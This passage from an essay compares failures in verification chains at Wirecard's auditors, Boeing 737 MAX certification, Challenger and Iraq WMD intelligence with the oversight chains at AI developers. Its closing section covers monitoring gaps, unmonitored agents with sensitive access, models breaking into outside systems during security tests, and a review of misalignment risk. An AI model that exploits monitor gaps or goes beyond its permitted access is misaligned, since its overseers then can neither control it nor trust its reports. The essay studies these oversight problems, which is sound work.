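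One of EY's early checks came close to the facts. The accounting firm Rödl & Partner reconstructed it from EY's files for a German parliamentary inquiry, in its *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021). In March 2015, EY's forensic specialists in Germany could not confirm that PayEasy existed, although it owed Wirecard €62.5 million, about 18 percent of everything customers and partners owed the group. They asked colleagues in the Philippines for help, and one visited the address Wirecard had supplied and found that PayEasy had moved out. The website didn't load, the telephone was always busy, and the newest document in the company register was from 2011.

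EY then seems to have put its questions to Wirecard's management board. On 13 March at 9:27, someone signing as PayEasy's financial controller emailed an explanation to Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer. At 9:30 he forwarded it to the chief financial officer, who sent it to the auditor at 9:58. EY's working papers contain no record of anyone checking the email, and EY concluded it had no objections. The visit had been a real back-check, but EY let the company it was auditing explain away the result.

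Rödl & Partner counted only work that EY had documented and could not rule out that other documents existed, so EY may have done more than they found. But the files show a similar pattern elsewhere. A €23 million payment on PayEasy's account came from a company that EY recorded as an unknown third party, and there is no sign that EY inquired further. In March 2017, according to heise online's *Wirecard scandal*, EY warned Wirecard in writing that it had too little proof of revenue from 2015 and 2016, and threatened to qualify its opinion. EY approved the accounts without conditions on 5 April.

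*Addendum II* (2021), by Rödl & Partner, examines the audit for 2018. EY had passed its test of the trust money based on a balance confirmation from the trustee. The confirmation lacked the account numbers that earlier ones had included, and nothing in the files shows that the trustee sent it directly to EY. The files also listed the trustee as secretary of a Senjo company, with no sign that anyone had looked into a conflict of interest. EY sent no confirmation requests to merchants, who could have said whether the partners processed their payments.

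After the *Financial Times* published allegations of fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, a second accounting firm, to investigate. In April 2020, KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* concluded that the evidence neither established nor disproved the partners' revenues for 2016 to 2018. KPMG had found bank statements for €85 million of the partners' payments, but it had only the trustee's word for about €1 billion more.

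KPMG found no discrepancy between the trustee's confirmations and Wirecard's books, but the two were almost certain to match because Wirecard's accountants had used the same confirmations to write the books, entering each quarter's new balance as a single sum. The trustee had quit in late 2019 and no longer answered questions. His recommended successor took over, and KPMG received no evidence that Wirecard had assessed the reliability of either trustee.

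Two of KPMG's other checks seemed more reassuring. Its investigators visited a bank in March 2020, and a branch employee told them that the bank held the money for Wirecard. Wirecard also supplied more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, which matched the partners' statements to within 0.017 percent. KPMG had not finished its work and did not treat either result as proof. It was still waiting for written confirmation from the department that handled such requests at each bank, which had been delayed by the pandemic. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later found that the partner business had probably never existed.

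KPMG reported that it could not establish the existence or amount of the partner revenues. Wirecard told investors in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) that both "have been verified" to the standard of an annual audit.

The paperwork for the money had been consistent for years, but in June 2020 the two Philippine banks that supposedly held it told EY directly that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. On 18 June, Wirecard disclosed in *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) that EY lacked sufficient evidence for the cash. The sum was about a quarter of the company's balance sheet, according to the South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing*. Four days later, Wirecard conceded in *Statement of the Management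 Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020) that the money probably did not exist.

EY has repeatedly said that the fraud deceived it and that its auditors worked professionally and in good faith. German auditing standards partly support this defence. They allow an auditor to treat a company's documents as genuine unless something suggests otherwise, and they state that fraud is harder to detect when top managers take part. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reported that the former head of accounting had admitted forging papers that KPMG requested. But the defence is stronger for the later forgeries than for the events of 2015, when colleagues within EY gave the auditors a reason for doubt.

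The German audit regulator fined EY and barred it for two years from taking on listed companies as new audit clients, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). The regulator made no formal finding on whether EY had acted with intent or negligence. In December 2025, the Federal Court of Justice ordered EY to open audit files to Wirecard's insolvency administrator, who is seeking €1.5 billion in damages. A Bavarian court has excluded investors' claims against EY from a test case. Whether they belong in it is a question for the Federal Court of Justice, according to Heuking's *Auditor liability in the Wirecard case* (2025).

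Whether the truth reached the top of Wirecard is also disputed. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, says that Marsalek, now a fugitive, deceived him (Stuttgarter Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess in München*, 2026). The judges at Braun's trial have called that account baseless (Rhein-Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess*, 2026). They plan to deliver their verdict on him and two co-defendants on 14 January 2027 (Heute, *Vor Wirecard-Urteil*, 2026).

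### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner design, but it relies on manufacturers' employees for much of the checking. Starting in 2009, Boeing managed a group of its own engineers who acted as the FAA's representatives. Their predecessors had reported directly to FAA staff. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found in 2020 that the FAA had eventually delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. An FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing representatives.

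The new aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered the software. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. According to the inspector general, Boeing told the FAA in its first briefings that the software modified an existing system and would seldom activate, so the FAA paid it little attention. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tail's control surface from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the FAA's main certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general that they did not. An international panel of regulators found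 in 2019 that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS in fragments, which made the whole system hard to assess.

The officials responsible for training relied mainly on Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft. In March 2016, he asked them to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. That November, after seeing the software activate at low speed in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Two months later, he again asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual.

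In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. But a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion. By their account, the chain first failed between the engineers and the pilot who represented them to the FAA.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds. In 2020, the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and the rules did not clearly require them to.

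Pressure and fear of the consequences of reporting it may partly explain such silence. When Boeing surveyed its representatives about their working conditions in 2016, 39 percent of those who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021, the FAA interviewed 32 representatives, and about a third described problems such as pressure or obstacles to openness. The FAA's sample was small, and neither survey shows that pressure changed a particular decision about MCAS.

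Congress tightened the arrangement in December 2020. The FAA must now approve individual representatives, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with their work. For critical systems, the FAA must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react, including the four-second assumption, before it delegates the related findings. However, in February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing could still retaliate against representatives through their pay and layoff rankings.

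The FAA also took back issuing the safety certificate for each finished 737 MAX, and later for each 787. It returned part of this work to Boeing in September 2025, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The wider delegation has continued under a three-year renewal that runs until 2028.

### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because rubber seals called O-rings failed to close the gap in cold weather. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, reported to managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who reported to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, who reported to headquarters in Washington.

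A presidential commission led by William Rogers reconstructed the evening before the launch. Freezing weather was on the way, and Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by telephone that NASA should not launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), the lowest seal temperature on any previous flight. Marshall's managers objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately.

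The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Two engineers repeated their objections and then gave up. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present decided in favour of the launch, and Thiokol faxed a signed recommendation to NASA. One of the engineers later testified that the meeting had reversed the usual burden of proof, because Thiokol had to show that the launch was unsafe rather than safe.

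Marshall's managers did not tell Houston or Washington about the objection. They considered it a matter for their own level and thought Thiokol had settled it by changing its advice. The officials who made the final decision also didn't know that Marshall had formally restricted launches in 1985 because of the O-rings, then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

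The engineers' case was weaker than it could have been. Their charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and these had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The commission added the flights without damage, and the pattern became obvious:

| Temperature of the seals | Flights | Flights with damaged seals |
|---|---|---|
| 66 °F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63 °F or below | 4 | 4 |

Everyone on the call could have asked for this comparison. NASA and Thiokol had the records, but no one had put them together.

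Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found a similar gap in estimates of how often a shuttle would be lost. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that working engineers put the risk at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer who had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had found that about 1 in 25 failed, and he thought NASA's extra care might bring the risk down to 1 in 100.

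*Challenger* was on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing at least one shuttle by then was 22 percent by the engineers' estimate and 0.025 percent by the managers'. Feynman could not tell whether the managers believed their figure or used it to reassure the programme's funders. If they believed it, the engineers' estimates had failed to reach them; otherwise, they were misleading the next link up.

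Not everyone accepts that poor communication was the main cause. The House science committee reviewed the same evidence in 1986 and blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, who knew the joint had problems. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that slight seal damage looked more normal each time a flight returned with it, and that people followed the rules as they understood them and managers did not knowingly gamble with lives. If she is right, passing the objection up the chain might not have been enough, because the officials above might have judged it by the same standards.

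### Access, competence and incentive

The three reasons for failing to verify all appear in these cases, often in different links of the same chain.

| Link | A check it could have made or requested | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Ask the bank about the balance | Incentive or effort |
| KPMG | Compare payments with bank statements | Access |
| FAA certification engineers | Review the final version of MCAS | Access and lack of time |
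| Boeing's FAA representatives | Compare the test result with the safety analysis | Incentive |
| Marshall's managers | Compare all flights by temperature | Competence and incentive |
| NASA's top officials | Ask Thiokol's engineers for their view | Access |

The entry for EY is the most debatable. EY had the skill to confirm a bank balance and did so in 2020, so a lack of skill or access doesn't explain its earlier audits well. Wirecard paid EY's fees, which gave EY a reason to avoid a quarrel, but the regulator made no finding about motive. The record would look much the same if EY had just been overconfident in familiar paperwork.

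In Tirole's model, the agent under inspection can reward the supervisor, and Boeing's representatives resemble that supervisor. At Wirecard and NASA, by contrast, the people at the top depended on intermediaries who controlled what information reached them.

Lack of competence is the hardest obstacle to identify in these records. Investigators can find out whether someone received a memo, but they have a harder time establishing whether that person would have understood it. The cases are therefore a limited guide to overseeing AI systems whose work no person can judge, whereas a bank clerk could have settled the central question at Wirecard.

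### Cases chosen because they failed

Inquiries examined all three chains because they had failed, so their records can't be used to estimate how often such chains fail. If 1,000 auditors each accept a balance confirmation that has passed through the client's hands, and one confirmation is forged, the inquiry will cover only the auditor who accepted the forgery and leave out the 999 who were equally careless but did no harm.

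The same problem affects the warning signs. Boeing's figure of 39 percent would mean less if a similar share of representatives at manufacturers without a disaster also reported pressure. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes it easier for them to pick the important memo out of thousands than it was for the managers who originally received it.

Selection can also hide failures, because chains that deliver false reports without causing a visible disaster leave no record of an inquiry. Wirecard's accounts passed for almost a decade, and there might never have been an inquiry if the company had replaced the missing money.

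The shuttle is a partial exception, because every flight is on record. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68, which is much closer to the engineers' estimate than to the managers'. But this is the failure rate of the vehicle rather than of the reporting chain, and nobody counted how many other objections Marshall settled at its own level or how many of them were right.

Surveys of ordinary projects avoid some of these problems because researchers don't choose the projects for having failed. In *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007), Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace asked project managers how often they biased their reports to superiors. The managers said they biased 60 percent of their reports and were twice as likely to make a project look better as to make it look worse. That would make about 40 percent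 of all reports too optimistic and 20 percent too pessimistic.

Snow, Keil and Wallace then combined these answers with a model of how often managers misjudge their own projects. They estimated that only 10 to 15 percent of the biased reports were accurate, and only because a pessimistic bias happened to cancel an honest error. An executive can't correct for this by treating every report as too optimistic, since some are already biased toward pessimism. Reports on riskier projects were not noticeably more biased, so the executive can't just concentrate on those either.

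A 2009 survey by Iacovou, Thompson and Smith found that projects with more optimistic reporting tended to perform worse. Optimistic reports may have delayed help, but managers of failing projects also have more to hide. In a 2014 review of this research, *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, Keil, Smith and colleagues warned that putting a senior executive in charge of a project can increase misreporting, because staff have more reason to impress a powerful boss. They also found that executives often ignored bad news when it did reach them.

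These surveys cover software projects, where a false report usually leads to lost money or delay. Their answers come from the people who shaded the reports, and some may have been as reluctant to admit it to researchers as they were to give their superiors bad news.

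## Intelligence reporting on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies told the government, with "high confidence", that Iraq had biological weapons. Their main evidence came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had described mobile factories that made germs and toxins for weapons. A foreign intelligence service was handling him and refused to let American officers question him. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq the following March. Curveball had made up the factories, and investigators who searched the country after the invasion found none.

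A presidential commission, known as the WMD Commission, reconstructed the case in the Iraq case study of its 2005 report. The intelligence agencies were in a harder position than Wirecard's auditor, EY, which could have asked a bank about the money. No Iraqi office would have given the agencies a believable answer about a secret weapons programme.

### A source nobody had tested

The foreign intelligence service interviewed Curveball and sent its reports to Defense HUMINT, the part of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that collects information from people. Defense HUMINT circulated almost 100 reports based on the interviews between January 2000 and September 2001. Analysts at the CIA and other agencies used them to write assessments, including the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint statement of what the agencies believed. Senior officials relied on such assessments.

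He spoke English and Arabic, his interviewers worked in another European language, and Defense HUMINT officers translated the results back into English. A CIA analyst said this had caused misunderstandings, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

The larger problem was that each link left it to another to check whether the source was telling the truth. Defense HUMINT officials told the WMD Commission that their service was just a "conduit", and they considered the source valid if the analysts believed the information.

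The analysts could test only whether the source's story was plausible. They checked whether it was consistent, made technical sense, and fitted what they already knew about Iraq. It passed, and American contractors confirmed that his design would work. But a working design shows only that such a factory could exist, and a trained engineer could have invented the design. The analysts could not establish from their desks whether he had held the job he claimed or why he was talking. The Commission considered those questions the collectors' responsibility, even for a source the collectors could not meet.

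The foreign intelligence service handling Curveball officially supported his reporting but was less sure in private. A CIA division chief recalled a lunch in the autumn of 2002 at which the service's representative said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the service would deny this if asked. In January 2003, the CIA's office in the service's home country warned that the service had been unable to verify his information. The CIA's leaders nevertheless accepted the analysts' confidence and the service's official support as sufficient.

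Only one American official, a Defense Department specialist, met Curveball before the war. Curveball claimed to have been present at a fatal accident, so in May 2000 the specialist tried to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. The result was inconclusive, but the specialist noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English. The foreign intelligence service had given his lack of English as a reason for refusing meetings with him.

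Satellite photographs offered a better check. Curveball had described trailers driving in and out of a particular site, but by 2001 photographs showed a wall across their route. The analysts discounted this evidence, suggesting that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. When CIA officers finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

The photographs were an anchor because they did not depend on anything Curveball had said. They failed as a check because the analysts could explain any result. Iraq had hidden much of its weapons work before the 1991 Gulf War, and the agencies had underestimated it. Afterwards, they tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that they also tended to regard informants who denied the weapons existed as lying or badly informed. Like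 Locke's king of Siam, the analysts rejected true reports because the reports contradicted their firm beliefs.

Some checks became possible only after the invasion. Investigators spoke to Curveball's former supervisors and learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident.

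Even a well-placed informant might have been wrong about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein told his senior commanders in December 2002 that it had none, but many of them apparently still believed he was keeping some chemical weapons in reserve. An honest Iraqi general could have passed that belief on to the CIA.

### How the doubts faded

The agencies' language grew firmer as Curveball's story moved into more important documents.

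| Date | What officials wrote or said about biological weapons |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has made them, but the agencies cannot confirm it |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq can make them in mobile units |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" them (high confidence) |

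Nearly all the detailed evidence on the mobile factories had arrived by September 2001, so new information explains little of the change after that. The relay experiments showed that language models drop hedges even without an incentive to do so, and the analysts also had a strong prior belief that pushed them towards certainty.

In the October estimate, the agencies described Curveball as a defector they considered credible. According to the WMD Commission, they apparently meant that his reports were technically plausible. A reader outside the agencies would have thought they had reason to trust the man himself. The estimate did not mention that the agencies had never had proper access to him or that the foreign intelligence service found him hard to handle.

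The agencies also attributed their claims about the mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources", but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them and three other people had supplied one each. Repeated items on one topic in the president's daily briefings similarly looked like growing confirmation, even when they all came from the same person.

Doubts about Curveball grew weaker as they moved up the CIA. At a meeting in December 2002, an officer in the division that dealt with the foreign service argued that nobody had vetted him properly, that his stories had improved over time, and that he had become less helpful after gaining the right to stay in his new country. A weapons analyst argued just as strongly that he was reliable. An assistant to the CIA's deputy director then summarised the dispute in a memo that listed the reasons for believing him and played down the division's objections.

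The division chief said that he warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, that Curveball might be a fabricator, and later mentioned problems with the reporting to the CIA's director, George Tenet. McLaughlin and Tenet denied this. The Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard the doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard the details. It found no evidence that anyone told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, about the doubts. Powell presented the mobile factories to the United Nations on 5 February 2003, after spending days removing doubtful material from his speech.

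Part of the trouble was that the people who doubted Curveball did not know how much depended on him. The division chief first thought his lunch conversation was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. The analysts knew how heavily they relied on Curveball, but they were also the most convinced by him.

### A discredited report that came back

One of the three supporting reports came from a defector introduced by the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged that he was making things up, and in May 2002 Defense HUMINT sent a notice that he was a fabricator. But it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts who later found the report had to remember the notice and realise that it applied to this man, whom the report did not clearly identify.

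By July, analysts were using the report again. It contributed to the October estimate and to Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech but did not object, because he did not realise the material came from the same defector.

Here, someone had already done the difficult part, finding out that the source was lying. The chain failed because Defense HUMINT had no procedure for ensuring that a correction reached everyone who had received the original claim. The delay was longer with Curveball. The CIA had travel records contradicting his story in January 2004 but did not formally recall his reports until May. Analysts told the Commission that some managers had been slow to abandon him because they worried about how it would look to their superiors.

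### Britain's sub-sources

The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by a British Committee of Privy Counsellors chaired by Lord Butler, examined similar problems. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) had five main sources on Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and their concealment, and two of them supplied about two-thirds of the reports it circulated in 2002. Neither had direct knowledge of the weapons. One reported accurately on some other matters, but on weapons he could only repeat what his contacts in Baghdad told him. The other had proved reliable on different subjects but was now quoting a new sub-source, whose reports SIS later seriously doubted.

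In September 2002, SIS also issued two reports from a source it described as new and "on trial". One of them made officials more confident that Iraq was currently producing chemical and biological agents, as they were finishing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons. To protect the source, SIS did not show that report to the government's leading technical experts. SIS withdrew both reports in July 2003. When it interviewed the sub-source who had supposedly provided the information, he denied having done so.

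Butler's committee thought "the length of the reporting chains" might be one reason why so many reports proved unreliable. The committee's best evidence is the man with contacts in Baghdad, who was accurate on some topics but had to rely on others for information about weapons. SIS was also asking trusted agents about matters outside their usual field and, because it had so few sources, giving untested ones more credit than usual. Because these causes operated together, the case doesn't show how much each extra link reduced reliability.

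A long chain can also distort a false story. Britain received reports about mobile factories through a foreign service. Their source was evidently Curveball, though the committee did not name him. SIS learned after the war that the reports had a technical detail wrong. Correct reports would have said that the factories produced a wet slurry, which does not keep as long as dried agent and is unsuitable for stockpiling. So even if his story had been true, it would not have supported Britain's judgment that Iraq held recently made stocks.

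In the mid-1990s, SIS weakened its internal check on the quality of reports. The officers who judged reports had worked separately from those who produced them, but SIS put both into teams whose leaders were responsible for the total output. A witness told the committee that this subjected quality control to the pressure to produce results, and that the officers doing the checking were increasingly junior. Much like the FAA's representatives inside Boeing, these officers worked for managers who were responsible for the output they checked.

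The head of SIS replied that the change was meant to make team leaders responsible for accuracy as well as volume. He said that SIS had introduced a tougher evaluation process between 1999 and 2001 but lacked the staff to apply it to every case. The committee accepted part of this defence. It had also examined British intelligence on other countries and on the nuclear smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and concluded that the procedures worked when SIS applied them properly. Because the committee considered these other cases, its findings are less prone to selection bias than those of inquiries that examine only failures.

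The later links performed better than the early ones. Butler's committee found no deliberate distortion. The Joint Intelligence Committee, where senior officials from the intelligence agencies and government departments agree on assessments, had generally reported the original material correctly, with suitable qualifications. An exception was its handling of a vague report that Iraqi forces could have chemical and biological munitions ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes. Officials believed the report referred to short-range battlefield weapons, but the assessment didn't say so.

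Ministers had seen warnings about how limited the evidence was, but officials left these out when they turned the assessments into the public dossier of September 2002. They also did not mention that some aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy would need substantial re-engineering before they could be used to enrich uranium. According to Butler's committee, no individual judgment in the dossier went further than the Joint Intelligence Committee's own, but together the judgments gave the impression of firmer evidence than existed. Qualifications can therefore survive several expert links in a chain and then be lost when someone rewrites the result to persuade a wider audience.

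### The Niger documents

The claim that Iraq had arranged to buy uranium from Niger was much easier to check than Curveball's story. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service sent the CIA three reports about the supposed deal. One included what it described as the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. On 9 October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents that included papers on the deal.

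The State Department passed the documents to CIA officers, who did not keep copies or send any to headquarters, because the papers had already gone to Washington through embassy channels. That month, the State Department's intelligence bureau warned the other agencies that the documents might not be authentic. CIA analysts obtained copies only several months later and did not examine them critically. In January 2003, they cited the uranium reports in a paper for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff without mentioning the doubts. In his State of the Union address on 28 January, President Bush cited the British government for the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

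The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations, recognised the forgery as soon as it reviewed the papers. The letterhead was wrong, signatures were fake, and officials had incorrect titles. One document cited an outdated law, and another mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", though that date was a Friday. The IAEA announced its finding on 7 March 2003, and the CIA agreed four days later (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*).

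The Niger papers had by then been in American hands for about five months. The CIA had the skill to test them without an agent in Baghdad or help from a foreign service, and could have found some of the errors with a calendar, but it did not look. The most decisive evidence about Curveball, including his travel records, was inside Iraq or under a foreign service's control, so greater diligence at headquarters could not have produced it. Still, the agencies also neglected some available checks, such as taking the wall seriously.

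The forgery does not settle whether Iraq had tried to buy uranium. Butler's committee judged the British claim "well-founded" because Britain had other reports about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999 and did not have the forged papers when it made its assessment. But in June 2003, CIA analysts told Tenet that there was not enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. Butler's committee described the British reports without publishing them, so its readers have to take its judgment on trust.

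### Judgments built on judgments

The Senate committee used the term "layering" for a different way in which uncertainty gets lost. Analysts build a new judgment on an earlier one "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments", as the Los Angeles Times quoted the committee in *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. According to a summary of its conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the committee found layering in only "a few significant instances".

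Suppose analysts think it 80 percent likely that a country has kept its old chemical weapons. If it has, they think it 80 percent likely that trucks seen at a depot are moving those weapons. If the trucks are moving weapons, they think it 80 percent likely that the country is also making more. The chance that all three judgments are right is 0.8³, or about 51 percent. But if each new assessment treats the previous one as established, the reader of the last one sees a likelihood of 80 percent.

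The WMD Commission found that intelligence agencies had estimated Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile at up to 500 tons, mainly because of the country's production capacity and gaps in its past accounting. The agencies then judged that Iraq had added much of this stockpile in the previous year, because satellite photographs showed what looked like munitions moving between depots. A later review concluded that the activity was probably ordinary military maintenance and supply work.

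Some of the apparent increase in activity at suspected weapons sites may also have come from an increase in photographs. Satellite coverage of the sites more than doubled from 2001 through 2002, and the analysts did not know how much it had increased. The photographs were accurate, but the analysts misread them because they did not know what instructions had been passed down the chain.

Layering can also carry an error from one subject to another. A senior analyst told the Commission that the chemical weapons specialists had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq didn't have much of a programme. Curveball's invented reports on biological weapons reversed that drift, although he had reported nothing about chemical weapons. The specialists reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones.

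Agreement among other countries' intelligence services provided less support than it seemed to. The services exchanged reports without revealing their sources, so several could rely on the same person and then treat one another's conclusions as confirmation. The same could happen within the CIA, where analysts often could not tell whether a series of reports came from several people or from one person repeating himself. Hiding a source's identity makes this kind of shared error hard to detect, but agencies have good reason to do it, since exposure can get an informant killed.

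### Rules for sources and uncertainty

The agencies began fixing some of the problems before the Commission reported. Defense HUMINT started attaching fabrication notices to the original reports, and in September 2004 the CIA introduced fuller descriptions of its sources. But in 2005 the agencies still had no electronic system for tracing which finished assessments depended on which source.

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in December 2004 to oversee all the intelligence agencies. The new office issued two sets of rules in 2007 and revised both in 2015. One of them, Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternative explanations, and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. The revised version assigns numerical ranges to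 words of probability, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 80 to 95 percent for "very likely". It also bars analysts from stating their confidence in a judgment and the likelihood of an event in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite the reports on which their judgments depend. It also encourages a short statement of the sources' overall strengths and weaknesses, including which sources matter most. Under these rules, the October 2002 estimate should have made clear that the case for mobile factories depended almost entirely on one man whom American officers had not been able to question.

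A provenance record of this kind would have given Powell a reason to ask more questions, but it would not have shown that Curveball was lying. Disclosure may also fail to change minds. CIA operations officers shared some of their concerns about Curveball with the weapons analysts, who went on believing him. The directives apply to analysts' written work, so they would not by themselves stop a politician or speechwriter from dropping the qualifications later.

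Evidence on how well the rules work is limited. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues had 15 people use criteria based on Directive 203 to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly with one another on the quality of the reasoning, even after training. Averaging several people's ratings gave much more consistent results, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters for each report. A single reviewer may therefore be unreliable at judging whether an assessment meets the standards. The study did not test whether assessments that meet the standards are more often right.

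## How AI developers' oversight has worked in practice

The largest AI developers now run reporting chains of their own. AI agents at the bottom write code and run experiments, automated monitors read records of what the agents did, and staff investigate what the monitors flag. Managers use the staff's findings to decide whether a model is safe to use or release, and the company then publishes an account of the risks. Outside evaluators may see more than the public, though the company decides how much more. Legislators, customers and the general public are the principals, because they have to act on what the company and its evaluators tell them.

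Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers most of this chain. It describes monitors that read agents' records afterward, controls that block some actions before they happen, and a review of each model before staff start using it. Claude, Anthropic's own AI, also reviewed the risk assessment, so it is a link near the top of the chain as well as at the bottom.

Some of these links failed without anyone noticing at the time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists another case the company admitted, in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and were not monitored.

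In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity and found three incidents. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

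Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Because Anthropic already knew about these four, they partly tested the search. But four cases are very few, and all were of a kind that earlier searches could find, so the result provides little evidence about incidents that Claude would not recognise.

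### METR's review of the August risk report

In the August report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026, up from its previous rating of "very low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

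An argument from limited capability expires as models improve. A stronger model with the same flaws, behind the same safeguards, could be dangerous.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. If the review would return a verdict of "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low, and 70 percent of the time when it is high, a "low" verdict should lower that estimate only to about 16 percent. If the review missed a high risk only 10 percent of the time, the same verdict should lower the estimate to about 3 percent.

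METR read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this, but not what the examples were.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's check of the text. The larger limitation is that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusion, but not whether its writers had left something out.

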